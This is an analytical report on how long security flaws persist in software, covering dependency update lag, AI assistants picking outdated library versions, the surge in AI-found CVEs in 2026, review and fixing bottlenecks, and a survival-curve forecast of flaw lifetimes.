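Most reused code, unlike pasted snippets and copied files, keeps a link to its origin. A program lists the packages it needs in a manifest file, and a package manager such as npm for JavaScript, pip for Python or Maven for Java downloads them. The program can get fixes the same way, but the update lag, the time between the release of a fixed version and its adoption, can last years.

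The update delay matters for flaws in code that other people install. If an assistant writes an unsafe query into a web application that runs on one server, the fix protects everybody as soon as the owner deploys it. If the query is in a published package, every program that uses the package has to update too. An analyst should therefore estimate the inflow of flaws into packages separately and add the update delay only for those flaws.

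### From the repository to the machine

A fix first has to get into a release. The developers of socket.io, a JavaScript package for network communication, merged a security fix in April 2012 and released it 89 days later. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019), in *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes*, examined 231 npm releases that contained a security fix. The median fix was 10 lines long, but the median release changed 219 lines. Users who need only the fix have to accept the other changes too, and some of those may break their programs.

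A version number indicates what kind of changes a release contains. In a number such as 2.10.0, the first part changes for a major release, which may stop existing programs from working. The second changes for a minor release, which adds features, and the third for a patch, which makes small repairs. More than a third of the 231 fixes came in a minor or major release.

The developers also have to announce the flaw, because automatic warnings depend on a published advisory. Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, compared the publication dates of 20,951 CVEs with the earliest trace of each flaw on GitHub. In 3,228 cases the trace was at least a year older. They studied 94 of these slow cases by hand and found a median of 9 days to patch the flaw and 619 days to disclose it. The sample contains only slow cases,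 so 619 days is not typical, but it shows that most of the delay in these cases was in disclosure. Until the announcement, users had no particular reason to update, although anyone could read the fix in the public repository.

People who run an older version of a program also need the fix, and applying it to that version is called backporting. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes the usual method, in which developers keep a separate branch for each old version, add security patches to it and release fixed versions at regular intervals.

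Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, searched open-source projects for fixes that were on the main branch but missing from the latest release. He found cases "in the thousands" (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). Many of the commits named the advisory they fixed, so the maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw, and attackers can find the same commits. Nisimi blames manual work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, small teams put features first, and some projects create a label that triggers automatic backports but never apply it. His figure counts cases, so it doesn't show what share of fixes go missing.

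The remaining steps are up to users. The Java library gemini 3.3.0 lists jackson-databind 2.10.0 in its own manifest, so jackson-databind is a direct dependency. Guava 15.0 is an indirect dependency, included because another package needs it. According to GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), the median JavaScript project had 10 direct dependencies and 683 in total. Its owner can update the ten by editing one file. For the others, the owner has to either wait for other packages' maintainers to update them or override the versions one by one. Finally, somebody has to install the new version on each machine.

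### Measuring the lag

Suppose a package publishes version 1.0 in January, 1.1 in March, 1.2 with a security fix in June and 1.3 in September. A program that still uses 1.0 in December has a version lag of three releases and a time lag of six months, the time since the fix came out. If 100 programs used a flawed version in June and 40 of them still do in December, the share still exposed is 40 percent.

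The share of users still exposed is the most useful measure for a forecast, because it works like the survival function S(t), with users in place of flaws. Time lag is easier to collect but can mislead. The monitoring company Datadog found that the median dependency in production services was 278 days behind its latest major version (cited in Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026, *YUL*), but many of the outdated dependencies may have no known flaw.

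Much of the lag comes from how manifests specify versions. A pinned dependency names a single version, so the version stays the same until somebody edits the file. A floating dependency names a range, and the package manager picks a version within it, usually the newest. By default, npm writes ranges that accept minor and patch releases, while Maven projects normally name one version.

In *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025) call a pin stale if a newer version with the same major version number was already available when the project published its own release. In a snapshot from May 2023, more than 60 percent of the projects that used the 500 most popular Maven libraries pinned stale versions of them. About 10 percent of the possible upgrades would have removed a known vulnerability, and 3 percent would have added one. Most stale pins are therefore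 harmless, but upgrading removes vulnerabilities about three times as often as it adds them.

### How the delays combine

The mean total delay is the sum of the mean delays at each step. This is why the mean time to a fix grew with each level of the Java dependency chains described earlier.

The share of users who wait a very long time depends mostly on the slowest step. Suppose each step finishes at a constant rate, and the slowest has a mean delay of M. After a long time t, the share still exposed is approximately

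C · exp(−t/M),

where C is a constant that depends on the other steps. To find C, the analyst computes M/(M − m) for each other step, where m is that step's mean delay, and multiplies the results. The quick steps change C, but only M determines how fast the curve falls.

The delays in this table are invented. The first row gives a starting case, and the other two show different ways of cutting its mean by six months.

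| Release | Direct dependents | Indirect dependents | Installation | Total mean | Exposed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 2 months | 18 months | 8.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 12 months | 0 | 12 months | 5.0% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 2 months | 12 months | 0.9% |

Removing all three quick steps leaves more than five times as many users exposed as halving the slow one, although both changes result in the same mean delay.

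This calculation assumes that everybody updates eventually. If a tenth of users never do, the share exposed after three years in the first row rises from 8.7 to about 18 percent, and it never falls below 10 percent. The mean delay is then infinite, so an analyst should separately estimate the share of users who never update.

### What package registries show

*Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) provides evidence that this group is large. The researchers mapped 541,753 Java libraries and 82.7 million dependency links, then traced known vulnerabilities through direct and indirect dependents. They counted a dependent library as affected if its latest version still brought in a vulnerable release.

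Most vulnerabilities either cleared quickly or persisted. In 18 percent of cases, fewer than half of the dependent libraries were affected by the time the CVE was published. In 59 percent, more than half of the libraries were still affected when data collection ended in April 2023. The remaining 23 percent dropped below half between those two dates. About 9 percent of all the vulnerabilities disappeared from the latest versions of every dependent library.

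The measure makes the tail look longer than it is for working software, because an abandoned library keeps its last version forever and counts as affected even if nobody uses it. Some vulnerabilities were also recent and had little time to clear. But abandonment can't explain the whole tail, because for 39 percent of the vulnerabilities, developers published new affected versions in the final month of the study.

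The researchers blame single-version declarations, which make up about 99 percent of declarations in Maven. Direct dependents blocked the fix on 35 percent of the paths where it failed to get through, and packages further along blocked it on 37 percent. In a simulation, they replaced single versions with ranges they had tested for compatibility, which cleared 90 percent of the affected releases. Changing only the direct dependents cleared 46 percent.

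They ran this simulation on Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021. Attackers could run their own code on a server by getting the server to log a specially written line of text. Within three months, the share of affected libraries that were still vulnerable fell to 65 percent. At a constant rate it would have reached 50 percent after about 145 days, but it took 308. Between 65 and 50 percent, the removal rate was a quarter of what it had been at first. After 15 months, 392 of the 973 popular GitHub projects that used the library still had a vulnerable version.

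*Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps* (Williams, 2026) reports that 46 percent of the 1,079 organisations in Orca Security's data were still exposed more than four years after the disclosure. Updating may still have continued after 2022. If the share of affected libraries had kept falling at the later, slower rate, about 11 percent would have remained by April 2026. An organisation with six programs, each with an 11 percent chance of containing the flaw, has about an even chance of having it in at least one. The share of organisations exposed therefore can't be used as the share of programs still exposed.

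A small number of flawed packages can affect much of a registry. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) covers about 4 million releases, of which 1 percent had a known vulnerability of their own and 46.8 percent had one only through indirect dependencies. Not all of these releases are open to attack, because a program may never run the flawed part of a package.

The same study reports a mean of about 1,700 days to patch a vulnerability, but also that most patches came within about 150 days. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if half the patches took 150 days or less, the other half would have to average about nine years. The 1,700 days also include the time before anybody knew of the flaw, so adding them to a source lifetime would count that period twice.

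Flaws seem to be lasting longer in other languages too. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) covers 31,267 reports on packages in ten programming languages. The average time before a fix rose by 85 percent over the study period according to the abstract, and by 95 percent between 2017 and 2024 according to the introduction. Truncation could produce much of this rise. The figure also measures how long packages kept their flaws, so it doesn't show that users have become slower to update.

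Maintainers of npm and Python packages often act quickly once they receive a report. Sridharkumar and colleagues cite an npm study that found a median of 11 days from report to fix. A study of PyPI, the main Python registry, found a median of two months, and 41 percent of the flaws became public before they were fixed. Users are slower to adopt the fixes. In the npm data of Chinthanet and colleagues, only 21 percent of dependent packages moved to the fixed version through a patch-level update, and packages that had already fallen behind needed more work to catch up. Floating versions probably help npm overall, since earlier research found that fixes spread more slowly in Maven.

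### Old versions from a model's memory

AI assistants can lengthen the delay by choosing library versions that are already old when they write the code. A model learns version numbers from its training data, where releases from several years ago appear far more often than recent ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside each imported library. Depending on the model, the median version had come out 9 to 31 months before the training data ended. For GPT-5.4 the gap was 16 months, so its typical choice was almost two years old when OpenAI released the model. Between 37 and 56 percent of tasks, depending on the model, included a version with a known CVE, and most of those CVEs were public before the training data ended. The models also tended to choose the same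 versions. For the popular library `requests`, 75 percent of their version numbers were 2.31.0, so many unrelated projects could end up with the same flaw.

Exposure in ordinary work is probably lower, because the researchers used only libraries with at least one known vulnerability. When a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases were also vulnerable. This step probably produced most of the cases of Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version in the results, because nearly all the models had training data that ended before 2026.

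Telling the models to avoid versions with known CVEs made almost no difference. Giving them a list of safe versions cut the share of exposed tasks to between 11 and 28 percent.

Agents can look up versions, which should reduce the problem. In November 2026, Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 tasks that called for a library without naming one. Opus declared an outdated version in 29 percent of valid runs and DeepSeek in 39 percent. The rate was zero for npm and PyPI packages, mainly because the agents used commands that fetch the newest release. The rate was 100 percent for GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps that projects use to build and test their code. GitHub Actions files have no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as v4 of a step whose latest version was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the rates were 10 percent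 for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek.

An outdated version is not always vulnerable. The label v4 follows the newest release in the 4.x series, so the project still gets security fixes if the maintainers backport them. The agents also chose some old versions deliberately, for example to support an old edition of Java.

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that checks each declared version against the registry and blocks outdated ones before the agent can save them. In runs where the agent first declared an outdated version, it switched to the latest release 93 percent of the time with Opus and 96 percent with DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes treated the correction as a possible attack because the suggested version was newer than anything in its training data.

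The effect is smaller in real projects than in the tests. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46 percent of the time, compared with 1.64 percent for people. A fixed version existed in 87 percent of the agents' cases. The fix required a major upgrade in 37 percent of those cases and 13 percent of the human ones, so the agents' choices were also harder to correct.

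Agents removed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while people removed 1,975 and introduced 659. The comparison may not be fair, because the human pull requests averaged about ten dependency changes each, while the agents' averaged fewer than two. Some of the human pull requests may also have been dedicated security updates.

Twist and Zhang (2025) found in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that agents added new dependencies in only 1.3 percent of 26,760 pull requests. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions in a similar set, so either a few pull requests add many packages at once or the two teams counted differently.

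The main effect on the forecast is that new users can join the exposed group after a fix is available. An assistant that recommends a flawed release has the same effect as copying at rate b in the previous section, so the number of exposed programs can grow even while existing users update at the usual speed.

### Automatic updates and malicious releases

Update tools such as Dependabot and Renovate open a pull request when a newer version of a dependency appears. In GitHub's data, from 2020 and earlier, projects that automatically received these pull requests patched 13 days sooner, or 1.4 times faster, which implies about 33 days instead of 46. GitHub owns Dependabot, and teams that turn it on may be more careful in other ways, so the tool itself may save less time. These bots act only on code that a developer has already pushed to the repository, and somebody still has to merge the change.

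AI agents could do more of this work, since they can edit the code that an upgrade breaks. In Singla and colleagues' data, updates made up 25.5 percent of agents' dependency changes, compared with 15.8 percent of people's. But the agents introduced slightly more vulnerable dependencies than they removed. More updates by agents may therefore not shorten the lag unless a registry or vulnerability check controls which version they choose.

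Updating quickly is also risky, because attackers sometimes publish malicious code as a new release of a trusted package. Orca Security describes a campaign that affected more than 796 npm packages with over 20 million weekly downloads, and reports that 11 percent of organisations had malicious packages in production. Akhavani and colleagues found that deliberately malicious packages accounted for 49 percent of npm vulnerability reports and 14 percent of PyPI reports. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports that half of organisations use some libraries within a day of release, before anyone has had much time to inspect them.

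Pinning offers limited protection. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) explains that npm installs the newest version a range allows, and that a project that pins its direct dependencies can still receive new versions of its indirect ones. Pinning also delays security fixes.

A cooldown is a compromise in which the update tool waits some days after each release before proposing it. A week's wait adds little to a lag of several hundred days, and it blocks any malicious release that somebody detects within the week. The wait does more harm when attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the release fixes. A project can let security fixes skip the wait, but it should first confirm that the release matches a published advisory, since an attacker can label a malicious release as a security fix.

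## Adjusting for AI tools that find and fix bugs

The removal rates in the earlier sections come from years when people did most of the searching for bugs, with help from fuzzers and scanners. AI systems now find flaws much faster, so lifetimes measured before 2026 may overestimate how long flaws will last in code that somebody scans and maintains. The size of the overestimate depends on whether maintainers can fix flaws as fast as the tools find them.

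### The rise in reported flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can search source code for vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

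Anthropic sells these models, and outsiders can check only part of its account. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises the company for withholding details. The CVE catalogue is a more independent record because many organisations contribute to it. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts CVE entries by month of publication.

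| Month | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 | High or critical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 48% |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 45% |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 56% |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 50% |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 46% |

The 2026 total passed 100,000 on 13 November (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to about 109,300 by 5 December, compared with 47,800 in all of 2025. The growth may be ending. The daily average rose by 26 percent from July to August but by only 5 percent from October to November, and Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, said in November that he saw signs of a peak.

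AI tools are only one cause of the rise in CVEs. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to organisations clearing backlogs of flaws that had no CVE number, growth in GitHub's advisories, and open-source projects receiving sustained scrutiny for the first time. According to Google researchers cited in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI without requesting a CVE number, so those flaws never enter the catalogue.

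The Linux kernel shows the same rise within one project. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a chart by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which each release from 6.9 to 6.19 had about 500 CVEs, 7.0 had around 1,000, and 7.2 had more than 1,500. AI tools caught most of the recent ones. The large majority are minor or affect obsolete drivers. Many may not be vulnerabilities, because the kernel team assigns CVE numbers to bug fixes on the principle that any bug could matter for security, as jericho (2026) explains in *what do 2025 cve numbers mean an intro*. But the team has assigned its own CVEs since 2024, so this practice can't explain a jump in 2026.

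### Finding, confirming, fixing and shipping

Removing a flaw from a project's releases takes four steps: finding it, confirming that it is real, writing a fix that works, and shipping the fix. If no step is overloaded, a flaw's mean lifetime is the sum of the four mean delays. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured a mean of about 49 months from introduction to fix. Suppose, as a guess, that finding the flaw took 48 of those months. A tool that finds flaws ten times as fast would cut the total to 5.8 months, provided the later steps took no longer than before.

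The later steps take longer if the same few people have to handle many more flaws, because a queue forms when flaws arrive faster than people can deal with them. The expected wait at the back of the queue, in months, is the queue's length divided by the number of flaws handled per month.

Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan open-source projects, and its public dashboard shows the progress of the findings. Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for 2 November.

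| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a release | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without outside review. That leaves about 28,000 candidates that nobody had reviewed or reported. About 4,100 more had passed review but not reached a maintainer. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace.

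Fixing has become a second bottleneck. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserves the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the flaws. Over the next 164 days they received 3,491 more reports and fixed 532 more flaws, so the number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 3.2 fixes a day, fixing them all would take 45 months even if no new reports came in. Adding this to the 4.8 months that the faster search takes in the example gives a mean lifetime of about 50 months, as long as before the tool arrived.

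That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Maintainers can fix the worst flaws first, Anthropic may miss fixes that come without an advisory, and some of the reports describe flaws that a project has good reason to leave alone. The data are also inconsistent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. The models also overrated severity. Among flaws that both the models and maintainers scored, the models rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

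Anthropic's figure for how long a fix takes is too optimistic. In May, the company reported that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs they knew about. Unless the average allows for the other 455, it has the truncation problem described earlier, because it leaves out the slow fixes.

A full queue also changes the shape of the survival curve. A team working at full capacity removes a fixed number of flaws each year, rather than a fixed percentage of those that remain. If a project has 600 flaws, gains 100 a year and can fix 150 a year, it needs 12 years to clear them all. If it can fix only 90 a year, the number of flaws grows by 10 a year, however good the search tool is.

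### Confirming takes more time than finding

The program curl, which transfers data over networks, has some 30 billion installations and a small group of maintainers. In May, its lead developer reported in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that security reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Until early 2026 many of the AI-written reports were worthless, and in February curl stopped paying rewards for reports. Since about March most have been detailed and technically sound.

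Better reports take longer to assess. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) said that assessing each report takes hours to days and that the fix is usually quick once the flaw is confirmed. At more than one report a day, assessment alone could occupy at least one person full time. In one week in April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. The project then refused all vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*.

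Many reports describe real bugs that no attacker could use. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, another AI tool, sent curl 45 findings. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected the other four (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Counting all 45 as vulnerabilities would overstate the number ninefold. The 36 bugs still took time to fix, and eleven of the findings were unresolved when Stenberg wrote.

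Finding flaws is cheap compared with reviewing them. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, security engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, at a cost of $128,000. Making the scan free would lower the total cost by about 0.25%.

Whoever runs the tool can review its findings before sending any to the maintainers. GitHub and Microsoft tried this in a pilot with six open-source projects, described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The AI produced thousands of findings, and after checking them the companies privately sent the maintainers only 99 reports. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer. This saves the maintainers work, but people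 or machines still have to do the filtering, and at the scale of Anthropic's 38,000 candidates, the queue forms at that step.

Companies that scan their own code avoid much of this delay, because the findings go to people who can change the code and are paid to do so. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, its scanning tool for businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. The open-source maintainers in its disclosure programme patched 3.2 a day. The two groups may count fixes differently, but a thirtyfold gap suggests that staffing affects the speed of patching more than the quality of the search does.

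### How often AI-written patches work

If people are the bottleneck, AI could write the fixes as well. Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password tested this in a study called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), using six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. One of the researchers, Keith Hoodlet, explains in Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they chose flaws less than two months old so that the models could not have memorised the real fixes.

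In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to fix each flaw, with varying instructions and tools. The results cover 6,080 attempts and exclude another 400 in which a model appeared to look up the official fix.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
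| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The clean-fix rate rose to 31 percent when the instructions contained only correct information about the flaw, and fell to 15 percent when they were wrong about its cause or how to fix it. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw only blocked the known route to it and left the dangerous code in place, where another route might reach it.

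These figures probably understate what AI can do for the typical flaw in AI-written code. The researchers chose vulnerabilities whose fixes needed changes in several places, whereas most of the security issues that Liu and colleagues found follow two simple patterns. Critics also told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back, and both companies have since released newer models. The figures also lack a human comparison, and people ship incomplete fixes too. Qu describes a January 2024 repair to the Linux firewall code that a researcher bypassed a year later.

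Each attempt cost between two and three dollars and about a quarter produced a clean fix, so a clean fix costs roughly ten dollars in computing. Identifying the clean fixes is more expensive. Anthropic, asked for comment by 1Password, recommended testing patches by running the code and keeping human experts as the final reviewers. Fixes would then still depend on experts, whose time was already the bottleneck.

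Failed patches also distort the data. Only 46 percent of the patches closed the original flaw without opening another, but a project that merged them unchecked would record every flaw as fixed. An analyst who counts AI-written patches as removals should first measure what share of them work on ordinary flaws, then multiply the patch count by that share.

### Shipping fixes faster

Vendors have responded with larger and more frequent releases. Hendrix and Faler cite a record 622 fixes in Microsoft's July update. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the curl project brought its October release forward by a few weeks after one serious report, and included fixes for 21 lesser vulnerabilities. Organisations, which were already slow to install updates, then have to install all of these fixes. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that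 Mythos had found.

Rushed updates can break things, but the evidence that they caused the outages of mid-November 2026 is weak. Microsoft's email, the US air traffic system, Chase bank and Apple's online services all failed within a week. Senator Mark Warner and parts of the press blamed organisations that were hurrying to patch flaws found by AI. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the aviation failure followed the replacement of old copper cable with fibre, and that Chase blamed a software bug. Apple blamed a faulty internal update, which may or may not have contained security fixes.

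Mark Giles, research director at the company that runs the outage tracker Downdetector, called the timing "a bit of a coincidence". He told Gioino (2026), in *'The whole internet screams at once'*, that large outages have become rarer since about 2022. Even so, the belief that patches cause outages could affect a forecast, because administrators who hold it may test every update for longer. The update lag would then grow while the earlier steps get faster.

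### A backlog or a lasting change

The number of flaws the tools find in the first year can't show whether they are clearing a backlog of old flaws once or have permanently raised the removal rate. A project that gains 100 flaws a year with a mean lifetime of six years has a steady stock of 600 flaws, and its developers remove 100 a year. The table compares a permanent tripling of the removal rate with a single sweep that removes half the stock, after which the old rate returns.

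| Time | Removals a year, permanent rise | Removals a year, after one sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 100 |
| Just after it | 300 | 50 |
| Two years later | 174 | 64 |
| Five years later | 116 | 78 |

In both cases the count of fixed flaws jumps and then falls, so a peak in the CVE numbers, if November was one, doesn't mean the tools have stopped working. The count stays above its old level for years with a permanent rise, but drops below it after a single sweep.

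The age of the flaws is a better guide, but finding old flaws is weak evidence by itself. At the start, the tools find flaws that are six years old on average in both cases, because they search the same stock. After two years of the permanent rise, the average age is still 5.4 years. The clearest sign would be the share of newly introduced flaws that developers find within a year, which would be 39 percent with the permanent rise and 15 percent at the old rate.

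Many of the bugs the tools have found so far are old. AISLE, which sells an AI vulnerability finder, discovered a curl flaw that had been in every release since March 2001. In his talk, Stenberg summed up the wave of fixes in spring 2026 with the words "These bugs already existed". Striking cases like these get the most attention, so they show that a backlog of old bugs exists but not how much of the rise it explains.

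Qu's kernel data provide a baseline from before Mythos. Of the bugs that developers fixed in 2024 and 2025, 60 percent were less than two years old and 6.5 percent were more than ten years old. Repeating the count for 2026 would show whether fixes have shifted towards older bugs. To test for a lasting change, an analyst would also have to follow the bugs introduced in 2026 and compare the share found within a year with the share for earlier years. The search effort at the end of each one-year window would have to be the same.

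Some of the change looks permanent. The curl project now has AI tools review each proposed change, and Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, credits them with stopping some new bugs before they are merged. In a forecast, that lowers the inflow of new bugs but doesn't change the removal rate. Linux maintainers have also deleted a batch of old drivers and a whole subsystem for ISDN, an old telephone technology, which together had dozens of CVEs. Deletion removes undiscovered flaws along with known ones, and the deleted code needs no later review.

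### Which code benefits

By November, Anthropic's programme had reported flaws in 680 open-source projects. But Liu and colleagues found AI-attributed commits in more than 6,000 popular repositories in three languages alone, and people have probably built millions of small applications with AI tools. A forecast should raise the removal rate only for code that somebody scans and maintains. For private code, this depends on whether the owner pays for the scan and for the much more expensive review. For abandoned code, the rate stays near zero even if somebody scans it.

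Attackers can search the same code. Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The 2026 count includes only 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year. Most of the growth seems to come from flaws that vendors had already fixed and announced, and the researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study the fixes. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

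*AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out an unannounced flaw from public clues, so keeping a report private gives maintainers less time to fix the flaw than it used to. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and has kept only the serious ones private (Stenberg, 2026). Public reports let more volunteers help with the fixes, but attackers can read them too.

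In code that nobody maintains, better bug-finding tools don't change how long a flaw lasts, but they raise the chance that an attacker finds it. A forecast should therefore record how many surviving flaws are in unmaintained programs that are still online, because the total number of surviving flaws doesn't reflect this added risk.

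## Building the forecast, with a worked example

The earlier sections estimate how many flaws enter software, how quickly they leave, and how copies and slow updates keep them in use. These parts fit into one survival curve if the analyst sorts flaws into groups and gives each group its own weight and removal rate:

S(t) = w₁·exp(−r₁·t) + w₂·exp(−r₂·t) + w₃·exp(−r₃·t).

Each w is the share of new flaws in a group, so the three shares add up to one. Each r is that group's removal rate per year.

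Google (2024) used a simpler model for Android. It simulated a code base whose developers gradually move to languages that prevent memory errors. The number of old vulnerabilities decays exponentially, so memory vulnerabilities fell sharply in the last simulated year even though the amount of memory-unsafe code was still growing. Google used one average lifetime for all vulnerabilities. A forecast for AI-written flaws needs several, since most seem to disappear within months and the rest may stay for years.

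### Choosing the unit, the clock and the groups

The inflow, weights and removal rates must all describe the same kind of flaw and use the same clock. If the inflow counts scanner warnings, the removal rates should come from warnings too. The example below counts merged flaws on the source clock, which starts at the merge and stops when a commit removes the flaw. Later corrections account for copies and installed versions.

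Dividing flaws into groups is harder. The project a flaw is in seems to matter more than what the code looks like. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript repositories. A model used up to 196 facts about each new line and its commit, file, author and project to predict which lines would later disappear with their file or in a large deletion. It ranked two lines from the same project correctly about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Projects differed far more, with one near the top of the range removing code 12.5 times as fast as one near the bottom.

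Small local edits were easier to predict, at 71 percent, but renaming a variable doesn't make an unsafe query safer. Rahman and colleagues got a similar result for files changed by AI agents. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether anyone would change it again than the words in its code. Predictions of when the change would come were little better than guesses.

*Forecasting the risk of software choices* (2024) is a precedent for using several curves. It describes a method that sorts libraries into clusters, for example by whether they have more than 10,000 lines, and fits a separate curve to each. For AI-written flaws, the most useful division is between maintained and unmaintained code. Flaws in maintained code need two groups, because some disappear early and others last.

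| Group | Flaws | Half-life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed early | 750 | 1 month | About three quarters of tracked AI issues had gone within months |
| Lasting, maintained code | 200 | 2.85 years | Historical record of fixed CVEs |
| Abandoned code | 50 | 10 years | Rough estimates of abandonment and of how fast old programs go offline |

The result in the first row is the least sensitive to its half-life. If that half-life were three months, about 47 more flaws would remain after one year and practically none after five. The 2.85-year half-life is the 1,041 days that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted to their CVEs, without correcting for undiscovered flaws. The 50 flaws in the last row follow from the earlier assumption that a tenth of merged flaws are in projects whose owners leave, and that half of those are still there at the last commit. The ten-year half-life is a guess, and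 it means that owners delete or switch off about 7 percent of the abandoned programs each year.

Nobody can say in advance whether a given flaw in a maintained project belongs to the first group or the second, but the forecast requires only the share in each. Abandoned projects are easier to identify because their commit histories stop.

### What happens to 1,000 flaws

With a half-life of H years, the share of a group's flaws still present after t years is 0.5^(t/H). After five years the maintained group has 200 × 0.5^(5/2.85) = 59 flaws left, and the abandoned group has 50 × 0.5^(5/10) = 35. Some column sums below differ from the listed totals by one because of rounding.

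| Group | Start | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed early | 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting, maintained code | 200 | 157 | 59 | 18 |
| Abandoned code | 50 | 47 | 35 | 25 |
| **All flaws** | **1,000** | **204** | **95** | **43** |

Abandoned code starts with 5 percent of the flaws. It has 37 percent of those remaining after five years and 59 percent after ten.

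AI tools that find bugs might shorten the half-life of flaws in maintained code. If it fell from 2.85 years to one, 147 flaws would remain after one year, 42 after five and 25 after ten. Of the 42, 35 would be in abandoned code. Faster search would not remove flaws in abandoned code, so almost the whole forecast beyond five years would depend on the initial 50 there and their ten-year half-life, the two inputs with the least data behind them.

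### From survivors to stock

The stock, meaning the number of flaws present at one moment, equals the inflow times the mean lifetime once the inflow has been steady for long enough. The mean lifetime of a group is its half-life divided by 0.69, which gives 0.12, 4.1 and 14.4 years. Weighted by the shares, the average is

0.75 × 0.12 + 0.20 × 4.1 + 0.05 × 14.4 = 1.63 years.

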